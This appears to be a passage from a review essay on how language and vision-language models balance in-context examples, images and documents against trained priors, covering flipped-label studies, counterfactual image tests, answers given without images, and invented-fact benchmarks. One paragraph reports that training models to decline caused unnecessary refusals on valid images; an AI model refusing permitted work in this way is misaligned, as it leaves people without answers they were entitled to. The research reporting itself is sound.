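Suppose a prompt contains four labelled reviews and then asks for the label of "I loved every minute". Here are four ways to label the examples:

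| Review in the prompt | Correct | Random | Flipped | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| I wanted my money back | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| The best acting this year | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| Dull from start to finish | negative | negative | positive | bar |

The random labels are right twice and wrong twice, which is a typical result of tossing a coin. The flipped labels are always wrong, so they follow a consistent rule. The abstract labels have no relevant meaning, so only the examples connect "foo" with praise.

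Now imagine three models. The recognizer sees film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", infers that it should judge sentiment, and answers from what it learned in training. The learner works out what each label means from the examples alone. The copier finds the example most like the new review and repeats its label. They would label "I loved every minute" as follows:

| Model | Correct | Random | Flipped | Abstract |
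|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| Learner | positive | a guess | negative | foo |
| Copier | positive | the label of the most similar example | negative | foo |

With correct labels, all three give the same answer. Flipped labels distinguish the recognizer from the other two, but none of the four sets reliably distinguishes the learner from the copier.

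### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, on average 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. They concluded that the models did not rely on the pairing of texts and labels to perform the task.

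The examples still helped in other ways. In three of four setups, scores fell by 3 to 16 points when the example texts came from an unrelated source. When random English words replaced the labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly. The examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text would appear and which answers were possible, even when they did not show which answer belonged to which text.

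The set of labels in the examples can strongly affect a model's answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models descriptions of animals to label "dog" or "cat", with eight examples in each prompt. When the examples were balanced between the two labels, the models labelled 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions correctly. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", accuracy fell to 12% or less. When the examples instead used five nonsense words as labels, four models assigned "dog" a probability below 0.2% and the five nonsense words a combined probability of 42% to 67%.

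Random labels usually leave both "dog" and "cat" in the prompt, which may be why they do so much less damage. Liu's results also show that labels can change a model's answer without teaching it a rule for choosing between the labels. From eight identical labels, the model may just infer that the answer is always the same.

### Why flipped labels test something else

A small loss under random labels shows that a model can do the task when the labels carry no information, but not that it would ignore labels that followed a consistent rule.

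A calculation with invented numbers shows how one model can be unharmed by random labels but follow flipped ones most of the time. Suppose that the model's own knowledge gives the usual label log-odds of 3, a probability of 95%, and that each example moves the log-odds by 0.3 towards whichever meaning its label supports. With 16 random labels, eight right and eight wrong, the effects cancel and the probability stays at 95%. With 16 flipped labels, the log-odds fall by 4.8 to −1.8, and the probability falls to 14%. With only four flipped labels, the probability would still be 86%, so a test with few examples could miss the model's response to flipped labels.

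In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped an increasing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples of each class. In a task with two classes, flipping half of the labels is the same as using random ones. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed fully flipped examples would score well below 50%.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% when the examples in the prompt had correct labels and 22.5% when every label was flipped, so it gave the flipped label 77.5% of the time. The smaller models' scores changed much less, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. Wei, Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the labels' usual meaning emerges as models get larger.

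The examples may still have had an effect when a model scores near 50%. If its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%, at least 30% of its answers have changed. The examples have then weakened the influence of the words' usual meaning without reversing it.

Instruction tuning made the models less likely to follow flipped labels. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% when every label was flipped, but their instruction-tuned versions did not score below chance. The same tuning improved performance with the labels "foo" and "bar", especially in the smallest model, which gained 9.6 points. It seems to have strengthened both the models' use of examples and their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings.

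### Recognizing a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) named the two abilities. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task from the examples and then applying prior knowledge. Task learning is picking up a new relationship between inputs and labels.

Their formal definition of recognition says that the pairing makes no difference. If the examples consist of inputs *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, a model that only recognizes the task satisfies

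*p*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = *p*(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ}).

The left side includes the pairs, but the right side includes only the list of inputs and the list of labels, so shuffling the labels among the examples cannot change the model's answer. In the film example, the flipped labels are a shuffled version of the correct ones, because both sets contain two positives and two negatives.

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets, using three families of models with up to 175 billion parameters. They used random labels to measure recognition and abstract labels to measure learning. Performance with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more examples, and even a model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above guessing with eight examples. Performance with abstract labels rose with model size and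 the number of examples. With 16 examples, two of the largest models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

The gap between correct and random labels also grew with model size. This helps explain the small losses Min and colleagues found, because most of their experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters.

Newer results suggest that random labels can considerably harm performance. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models that accept images 32 examples with shuffled labels. On simple drawings, the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 81.1% with no examples to 57.5%. The 2-billion-parameter version barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%, likely because it made little use of the labels rather than because it was more robust.

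In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) found that the share of correct labels clearly affected several models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so size does not fully explain whether correct labels matter. These models included transformers, the usual design for language models, and state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. More examples helped only when most of the labels were correct.

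Wang, Tse and Zhu also replaced each correct label with a particular wrong one and scored the models on whether they followed the new rule. Every model scored higher than it had with no examples, which they take as evidence that all the models can learn unfamiliar associations from a prompt. But the score with no examples can be far below chance. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy on a two-way task scores 20% when the labels are swapped, so it could gain 30 points by switching to random guessing. Showing that a model follows the new rule more often than not also requires comparing its score with chance.

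### Measuring both influences

Testing a model with both correct and flipped labels can separate the influence of the examples from that of the label words, using the same method as for agreeing and altered documents earlier. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3 models 12 examples and measured the log-odds of the label that the examples supported. Half the sum of the log-odds with correct and flipped labels is the part due to the examples, and half the difference is the part due to the label words.

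| Model size | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Due to the examples | Due to the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both influences grow with model size, but the influence of the examples grows faster. The 8-billion-parameter model favors the flipped label by odds of about 2.9 to 1, while the smallest model is almost evenly split. The examples affect even the smallest model. If they didn't, its result with flipped labels would be about −2.18, the negative of its result with ordinary labels.

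As with documents, the calculation assumes that the examples are equally strong in both conditions. It also doesn't show how the examples influence the answer, and the model could be copying from them.

In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, both influences were about 2.5 times as strong as in the original. The influence of the words relative to that of the examples hardly changed, rising from 0.88 to 0.92. Unlike PaLM in the 2023 study, this model did not become less likely to follow flipped labels. Its log-odds for the flipped label were 0.55, slightly higher than the original model's 0.35.

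None of these flipped-label studies tested a leading model from 2026, so they don't show how current ones would behave. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) reports a small demonstration in which older models saw "7 - 4 = 11" and "5 - 2 = 7" and were then asked for 8 − 3. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered 11, as if the minus sign meant addition, while GPT-3.5 answered 5. But 11 is also the answer in the first example, so a model could have copied it without working out the rule. A query such as 9 − 3 would have avoided this problem, because the new rule gives 12, which appears in neither example.

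### An override rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues that small models cannot flip their labels. The study tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using up to eight examples. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero in every condition.

The override rate is zero by definition, because the formula counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one. For a positive review, the true label is POS and the flipped label is NEG, so no answer can match both. Even a model that followed every flipped label would have an override rate of zero.

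A more useful measure is the share of answers that match the flipped label, which Krishna Kumar calls prompt alignment. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it was 51.6% on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. Guessing would give 50%. To differ significantly from chance at the usual 95% level, the 52.6% result would need at least about 1,400 independent answers, and the 51.6% result about 3,750. The paper doesn't report the size of its test sets, so it isn't clear that either result is better than chance.

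But chance is the wrong comparison for deciding whether the examples had an effect. The model's answers with correct examples provide a better one. These are the shares of answers that gave the flipped label on the second set of reviews, SST-2, calculated from the reported accuracies:

| Model | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 8.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 7.5% | 52.6% |
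| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.2% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.9% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.8% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.3% | 18.4% |

The flipped examples raised this share in every model, by 9 to 55 points. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B followed the flipped labels 34% of the time with four examples and 63% with eight, so its share might have risen further with more. Wei, Wei and colleagues used 32 examples for a two-way task.

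The prompts also kept the ordinary instruction to act as a sentiment classifier and label the review as positive or negative. Flipped examples contradicted this instruction. A model that gave the ordinary label may have been following the instruction, so removing the instruction would test the examples more fairly.

Some of the results support Krishna Kumar's view that flipped examples confuse models more than they teach them. In a task with four news topics, the instruction-tuned Llama gave the true label 44% of the time, the label required by the new rule 21% of the time, and one of the other two labels 35% of the time. With correct examples, it was wrong only 14% of the time. Most of the additional errors therefore did not follow the new rule. Overall, the data suggest that eight flipped examples strongly affect most of these models but rarely make them follow the new rule consistently.

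### What abstract labels can show

Abstract labels avoid the conflict with ordinary meaning. A model that correctly answers "foo" must have used the examples or made a lucky guess. Pan and colleagues noticed that even symbols can have associations, such as "0" with negative reviews, so they assigned the symbols to classes at random for each prompt.

It is less clear that the model has learned a new task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, point out that a model can find an example similar in meaning to the input and repeat its label. The model can already tell praise from complaint and only has to work out which label the prompt uses for each.

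They tested this with Llama-3-8B. In one task, a randomly chosen mathematical rule assigned words to ten labels, and the model had to infer the rule from the examples. Its accuracy was close to 10%, the level of random guessing. The rule was learnable in principle, because a smaller model succeeded after training on that kind of task. In another task, the same ten pairs of words and labels were repeated, so Llama-3-8B only had to find an earlier copy of the pair and repeat its label, and it did much better.

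In a related experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained small models on one type of mathematical rule with many different labels. The model trained on the widest range of labels could then use labels it had never seen. It failed when the inputs had to be sorted by a different type of rule, even though the right label was very likely to appear among the examples.

Gao and Gao searched for this kind of lookup inside three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At each label in the prompt, the model's internal state recorded both the label and the class of the sentence before it, such as praise or complaint. When the model reached the new sentence, about ninety of its components, called attention heads, compared that sentence's class with the recorded classes and copied the labels stored with the matching ones.

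To check what the heads were matching, Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence and kept its label. A sentence from the other class lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 2.87, while a different sentence of the same class and length changed them by only 0.08. The model therefore matched the test sentence to a class and copied that class's label, rather than just matching similar wording.

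The model does use the prompt here, since swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the examples reverses its answer. But it learned the classes themselves in training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that success with abstract labels might be an advanced form of task recognition, which seems a fair description. To show that examples taught a model a new distinction, a test needs a rule the model doesn't already know and new cases it can't answer by finding a matching example.

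Tests with abstract labels can also underestimate how much examples influence a model in ordinary use. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the examples contributed 3.90 to the log-odds when the labels were ordinary words. The total log-odds were only 2.43 with abstract symbols and 1.88 with rare words. Gao and Gao found that more attention heads take part in copying a label when it is a familiar word.

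### Training on arbitrary labels

Training can make a model depend more on its examples. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further trained instruction-tuned PaLM models on 22 classification datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the ordinary labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters from a set of about 30,000. A model could not determine which symbol to give without using the examples. This method is similar to training on paired documents that support different answers.

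On 11 new tasks without instructions or meaningful labels, accuracy rose by 5.5 to 11.1 points. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, lost 6 to 7 points when the labels had their ordinary meaning, so this kind of training can also weaken useful knowledge.

The training included no flipped labels, but it made the models follow them more often. Scored against a flipped answer key, the models improved by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion. But they had started far below chance, and on average they still did not do significantly better than guessing. On a few datasets, they followed the flipped labels much more often than chance.

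A model can also be trained directly on the flipped task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped the answers "yes" and "no" in a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Examples in the prompt worked poorly by themselves. Training on the task worked much better, especially when the model also received examples. But the trained model may have learned the new rule before it saw the prompt, so this result doesn't show that the examples taught it the rule.

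### Examples that draw attention to evidence

Correctly labeled examples can also help a model rely less on its memory. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this with 650 ordinary images and 510 counterfactual ones, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. The questions were about number, color, shape, direction or position. Where possible, the examples included equal numbers of ordinary and counterfactual images.

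With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on counterfactual images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. A 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on counterfactual images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Gains in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions were smaller and less concentrated on the counterfactual images. A test containing only ordinary images, where the model's memory and the picture agree, would not have shown most of the benefit.

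Ordinary images also left less room for improvement, but that does not explain the whole difference. The 32-billion-parameter model started at 86.9% on these images, so it could have gained up to 13 points, but it got slightly worse.

Wang, Wu and colleagues checked whether a longer prompt or a familiar format could explain the gains. On questions about animals' legs, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 32.1% with no examples and 54.4% with 16. It scored 28.4% when blank images replaced the pictures in the examples, 34.6% when the examples were about animals' colors, and 43.5% when they involved counting simple shapes. The content of the examples mattered, and counting examples helped even when they showed shapes instead of animals.

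The examples did not reliably improve counting itself. When the model counted 8 to 16 simple shapes, with no animal to suggest a familiar answer, examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that examples can lead a model to use an ability it already has but don't consistently strengthen a weak one.

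## Do models that answer questions about images look at them?

An ordinary photograph is usually agreeing context. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, can recognize a rabbit in a photograph and answer that it has two ears without counting them. Its answer depends on recognizing the rabbit, but not necessarily on how many ears the image shows. Showing the model a rabbit with four ears tests whether the answer depends on the number shown.

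### Counting ears, legs and wheels

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built a test from pairs of ordinary and altered images:

1. They chose familiar subjects with a well-known number of some part, such as a car's four wheels.
2. They had Nano-Banana, an image generator from Google, make a realistic picture with the usual number.
3. They had the same generator change that number and keep the viewpoint, lighting and background the same.
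4. They checked every pair by hand for realism and for a clear view of the changed part, and regenerated any pair that failed.

This produced 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, from mammals to flags and logos. A typical question is "How many legs does this parrot have?", and its four options include the usual number and the number in the altered image. The researchers avoided yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer yes, and kept most of the counts small because models count less accurately as numbers grow.

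Fourteen open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

The human scores somewhat overstate people's accuracy, because each answer is the majority vote of 25 people. If each person were independently right 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten images were altered, so they had reason to expect altered images. But passing required at least 87.5% accuracy, so most of the gap between people and models is probably real.

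On the altered images, models gave the usual number 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time. The usual number therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with an expected 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. These averages imply a persistence rate between about 34% and 43%, so more than half of the correct answers on ordinary images changed when the image did.

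Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered images, where the open-weight models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.6% and 62.1%. Someone who needed a model to spot unusual or defective objects could easily pick the wrong one based on its accuracy on ordinary images.

Models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed parts, compared with 22% to 36% when it added parts. Accuracy on altered images also fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, so difficulty with counting probably explains some of the errors. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't fall this way, presumably because a model can get the number of legs on a spider from its training instead of counting them.

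### Why do models give the usual number?

Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether several changes would make models rely less on the usual number. The table shows how each change affected average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about altered images.

| Change | Models tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject's name with a generic one, such as "this animal" | 16 | Almost none |
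| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points |
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 points |
| Letting the model reason before answering | 4 | +3.8 points |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points |

Using generic names in the question made almost no difference, so the word "parrot" does not prompt the usual answer. The model can recognize the parrot from the picture. Blurring everything except the area around the legs improved the answers. Because blurring makes the subject harder to recognize, this suggests that recognition leads the model to recall the usual number. But this blurring also shows the model where to look, which could explain the improvement.

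The main results are for models with reasoning switched off. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on for only four open-weight models, with one run each, and not for Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna. Those two models may do better on altered images when they can reason first.

The last test concerns attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to a step of the model's computation. In two models examined closely, the counted parts received 35% and 20% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. The researchers then increased attention to those parts in selected attention heads. This corrected some answers without adding visual information, so they concluded that models have the evidence they need but underuse it.

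That is a reasonable explanation for the corrected answers, but they are a small share of the errors. The gain was 3.3 points, while the gap between ordinary and altered images was 42.1. The researchers acknowledge that this gain is an upper estimate, because they used the best of 12 settings for each model, which can produce a gain by chance. The method also relied on boxes that people had drawn around the changed parts, so the model had help finding them. In the errors that were not corrected, the model may never have encoded the correct number.

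### "This" strawberry and "most" strawberries

Models can also make the opposite mistake and follow the image when the question is about general knowledge. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a set of images of objects with unusual colors or sizes, such as a blue strawberry or a fly larger than a strawberry. For the blue strawberry, they asked "What color is this strawberry?" (blue) and "What color are most strawberries?" (red). A model that always follows the image, or always follows its memory, gets only one of the two right.

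Here are the accuracies, in percent, for two of the three models they tested:

| Model and task | "This", ordinary image | "This", altered image | "Most", ordinary image | "Most", altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next, color | 82 | 82 | 84 | 38 |
| LLaVA-Next, size | 90 | 82 | 90 | 32 |
| Qwen2-VL, color | 85 | 84 | 87 | 47 |
| Qwen2-VL, size | 98 | 94 | 97 | 23 |

Altering the image lowered accuracy by at most 8 points on the "this" questions, but by 40 to 73 points on the "most" questions. Many of the color errors on the "this" questions were disagreements about similar shades, such as gold and yellow, rather than signs that the model had ignored the picture.

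These models seem to rely on the image too much, whereas the models in CounterCount seemed to rely on it too little. The tasks may explain the difference, since color covers a whole object and is easy to see, while a missing leg is a small detail that requires counting. This is only a guess, because the models also differ. But a model that passes a test about color may still miscount an animal's legs.

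In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They showed each model a recolored object and asked either what color it was in the picture or what color it usually is. They then swapped parts of the model's internal state between the runs for the two questions and identified a small group of attention heads, 2.5% to 4.8% of the total, that helped determine which color the model gave.

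Switching off these heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers that had correctly given the usual color, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those that had correctly given the color in the picture. The researchers conclude that these models follow the image by default and need these heads to answer from memory.

However, the two runs used the same image and different questions, so the heads may partly be responding to the word "usually". The researchers also looked for important heads by changing the image instead of the question. Switching off those heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers based on the picture. They analyzed only cases where the model answered both questions correctly, so their results don't explain why a model asked to count the legs in a picture would give the usual number instead.

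### Does the image matter when it agrees with memory?

Results from conflict tests apply to ordinary photographs only if models process agreeing and conflicting images in similar ways. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested this in open models. Many of its images came from a collection of strange scenes, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. If a model associates pirates with parrots, that association conflicts with the picture.

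The study counted an image as conflicting only if the model scored the expected answer above the image's answer when it had no image. It then measured the margin with the image present, which is the model's score for the image's answer minus its score for the expected answer. Across eleven models, the image's answer scored higher 64% to 82% of the time.

Both the clarity of the image and the strength of the model's expectation affected the result. They fitted the equation

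log-odds that the image wins = *a* log *τ* − *bπ* + *c*,

where *τ* is the clarity of the image and *π* is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer without it. The other three terms are constants fitted to each model. As in the earlier account of memory and documents, the two influences add up. Both had a reliable effect in ten of the eleven models, but together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in results, so they can't predict individual answers well.

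To find out how the image affects the answer, they traced its path through the network:

1. They made a gray copy of the image, which usually weakened the evidence and lowered the margin.
2. They ran the model on the original image, but replaced its internal state in one group of layers with the state from the gray copy. They did this either where the model processes the image or where it produces the answer.
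3. If the replacement lowered the margin as much as the gray image had, the relevant evidence was at that place in those layers.

The evidence moved from the image positions to the answer position 53% to 74% of the way through the network. A small set of attention heads then helped write it into the answer. Switching off 20 of these heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers in which the image had prevailed, in seven of the eight model designs tested.

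They repeated the analysis on images whose answer the model already preferred without seeing them. In all nine models compared, the evidence moved at about the same depth as it did for images that conflicted with the model's expectation, and switching off the heads lowered the margin by a similar amount. The same pathway therefore carries evidence from the image whether or not that evidence conflicts with what the model expects.

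Islam and colleagues found signs that models process agreeing and conflicting text differently, but Vankadaru and DuTell found no such change in the pathway for images. This makes conflict tests with images more relevant to ordinary use. Still, if a model already strongly favors "parrot", a picture of a parrot can increase its margin over other answers without changing the model's answer.

The agreeing images also came from the collection of strange scenes, so they were not typical photographs. The researchers did test three closely related models on NaturalBench, which pairs each yes-or-no question with two photographs that have different answers. Accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower when the photograph contradicted the answer the model gave without it. Much of this drop came from a habit of favoring yes or favoring no rather than from knowledge of the objects. Some of the earlier findings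 did not hold on NaturalBench.

Removing the image's influence was easier than increasing it. Strengthening the selected heads corrected 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had given the expected answer instead of the one shown in the image, but sharpening the important object in the image did not help. In both this study and CounterCount, adjusting the model's internal processing corrected only a minority of the errors.

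### Questions with no image at all

Several 2026 studies asked models questions about images without supplying the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" Every leading model they tested described details of the missing image without expressing doubt, on average more than 60% of the time. They call this a mirage.

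They also ran four models on six standard image and video tests without the images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. As with other closed-book scores, this figure includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images would still score about 50% by guessing at random, which is two-thirds of its usual accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a large chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On new questions from the same test, it outperformed all the leading models they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Like the early reading tests described above, this test had patterns in its questions that a model could learn without using the supplied material.

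When no image was given, GPT-5.1 usually did worse if the prompt said the image was missing and told it to guess than if the prompt only asked the original question. Test designers who tell models to guess may therefore miss some questions that can be answered without an image.

Not every image test has this weakness. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them. The gap was much smaller in *MedQA-MM*, where Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found average accuracies of 63% with the full input and 54% with only the text across six sets of medical questions.

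Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training may not correct this problem. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. The difference in their training loss is

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

which is the amount of information that the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. If the question nearly gives away the answer, this difference is small, and training does little to favor the model that uses the image. If each question appears with only one image, the difference is zero, as in Xu and colleagues' proof for documents.

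They also trained models to decline when the image was blank or did not match the question. Across ten base models, this reduced the share of such questions that produced a mirage from 45–88% to 3–18%. It also caused some unnecessary refusals when the image was valid, at rates ranging from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that a high score without images doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked yes-or-no questions about a medical finding, then replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. The correct answer stayed the same in one condition and reversed in the other.

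The first condition is a control, like the paraphrased documents described earlier. Three of the five vision-language models changed their correct answers much more often when the correct answer reversed, so they were using the X-ray, but they still kept about half of the answers they should have changed. Another model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. The fifth, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed its correct answers about equally often in both conditions (15.0% when the correct answer reversed and 13.6% when it did not).

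A text-only medical model scored 55.3% overall, higher than LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B. It scored 91.8% on a subset where every finding was present, although always answering yes would have scored 100% there.

A model may also keep its answer after a swap because it looked at the new X-ray but failed to see the difference, rather than because it relied on memory. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

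## Are invented facts a better test than false ones?

A model that gets a question about an altered document wrong may have trusted its memory over the text, or it may have misunderstood the text. If the question is about something that doesn't exist, the model has no memory of it to trust. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, illustrate the difference with bigos, a Polish stew, and an invented dish called Zorg:

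| Version | Document | Question | Log-odds of the document's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Bigos is a stew. | What is bigos? | *v* + *u* |
| Contradicting | Bigos is a cake. | What is bigos? | *v* − *u* |
| Invented | Zorg is a stew. | What is Zorg? | *v* |

The last column uses the earlier simplified account, in which memory contributes *u* to the log-odds and the document contributes *v*. The result depends on both *u* and *v* in the contradicting version, but only on *v* in the invented version, because the model has no memory of an invented fact.

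If *u* and *v* are both 2, the model gives the document's answer 98% of the time in the agreeing version, 88% in the invented version and 50% in the contradicting version. It appears to read well when the facts are invented and poorly when they are false. Both results are valid, because the invented version measures whether the model can use a document and the contradicting version measures whether the document overrides the answer the model would give without it.

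Unlike the recent facts in LiveBrowseComp, invented ones don't turn up in later news, and a program can generate more if a published test ends up in training data.

### Imaginary facts and hypothetical statements

The idea predates large language models. In 2015, the test built from CNN news stories, described earlier, replaced names with anonymous markers for much the same reason. Basmov and colleagues applied the idea to models from 2023. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, and used each answer as a one-sentence document. They changed "women's rights" to "immigrants' rights" for the contradicting version and replaced Wollstonecraft with "the Zogloxians" for the invented one.

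All the models scored almost perfectly on the agreeing and invented versions. On the contradicting version, GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, and so did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. Llama 2, Mixtral, and GPT-4 with the other prompt were almost unaffected. In a manual check of errors on plain statements, 93% of the errors were refusals to answer and 7% repeated the remembered fact. A contradiction can therefore lower a model's score without making the model repeat the remembered fact.

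Basmov and colleagues then changed the statements so that they no longer answered the question. In one, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. This doesn't establish what they fought for, so the model should abstain. Every model did far worse on such conditionals, and on statements with "might have" or "could have", than on plain statements. About 95% of ChatGPT's errors on the reworded invented statements came from ignoring the words that made them negative, doubtful or hypothetical.

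Most models did better on these hypothetical statements when the content contradicted a known fact. The contradiction made the models more likely to abstain, which happened to be correct. A test with only false facts would have overstated how well the models understood conditionals. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the same problem can arise whenever a test rewards abstaining.

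Removing memory as a source doesn't make a test easy. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, had experts write 500 documents containing new, altered or little-known material, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the documents and 23.7% of all tasks with them. It was the best of the ten models tested, which averaged 17.2% in February 2026. Nearly all of its successes required the document, and most of its failures probably came from the difficulty of the tasks. (Some of the documents changed real history or science, so memory may still have interfered in places.)

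### Asking the same question about real and invented things

A low score on invented facts is hard to interpret without a comparison. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that the reasoning may be too hard, or the model may lack background knowledge it normally relies on. They built two versions of a collection of more than 6,000 linked documents, one with real names and one with invented names. In the second version, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, but the facts connecting them stay the same.

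They call the difference in performance between the two versions the knowledge advantage gap. Letting models search the documents narrowed the gap but did not close it. Recall could explain part of the remaining gap, because a model can fill in a real fact that its search missed but not an invented one.

Tests that supply the document directly avoid this complication. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document, which gave 12,000 invented counterparts to the 1,200 original questions.

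Replacing every name, number and date can easily produce nonsense, so each document has its own rules for the replacements. If an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, and new values must be close enough to the old ones to avoid impossibilities such as a lifespan of 800 years. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, rules and new names, and the researchers checked that the names did not already exist. Fifteen people reviewed the drafts and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

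The questions should be the same for real and fictitious passages. An earlier benchmark, CofCA, used different questions for each and reported that models did worse on the fictitious passages. Tighidet and colleagues argue that a difference in difficulty could explain the entire gap. Without a matching real question, researchers also cannot check whether a wrong answer repeats a remembered fact.

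### Lower accuracy without the old answers

All nine models in MemoReason did worse on the fictitious documents. The table shows accuracy on all questions and the drop in accuracy on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document.

| Model | Real documents (%) | Fictitious documents (%) | Drop on reasoning questions with changed answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 7.8 |
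| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 6.6 |
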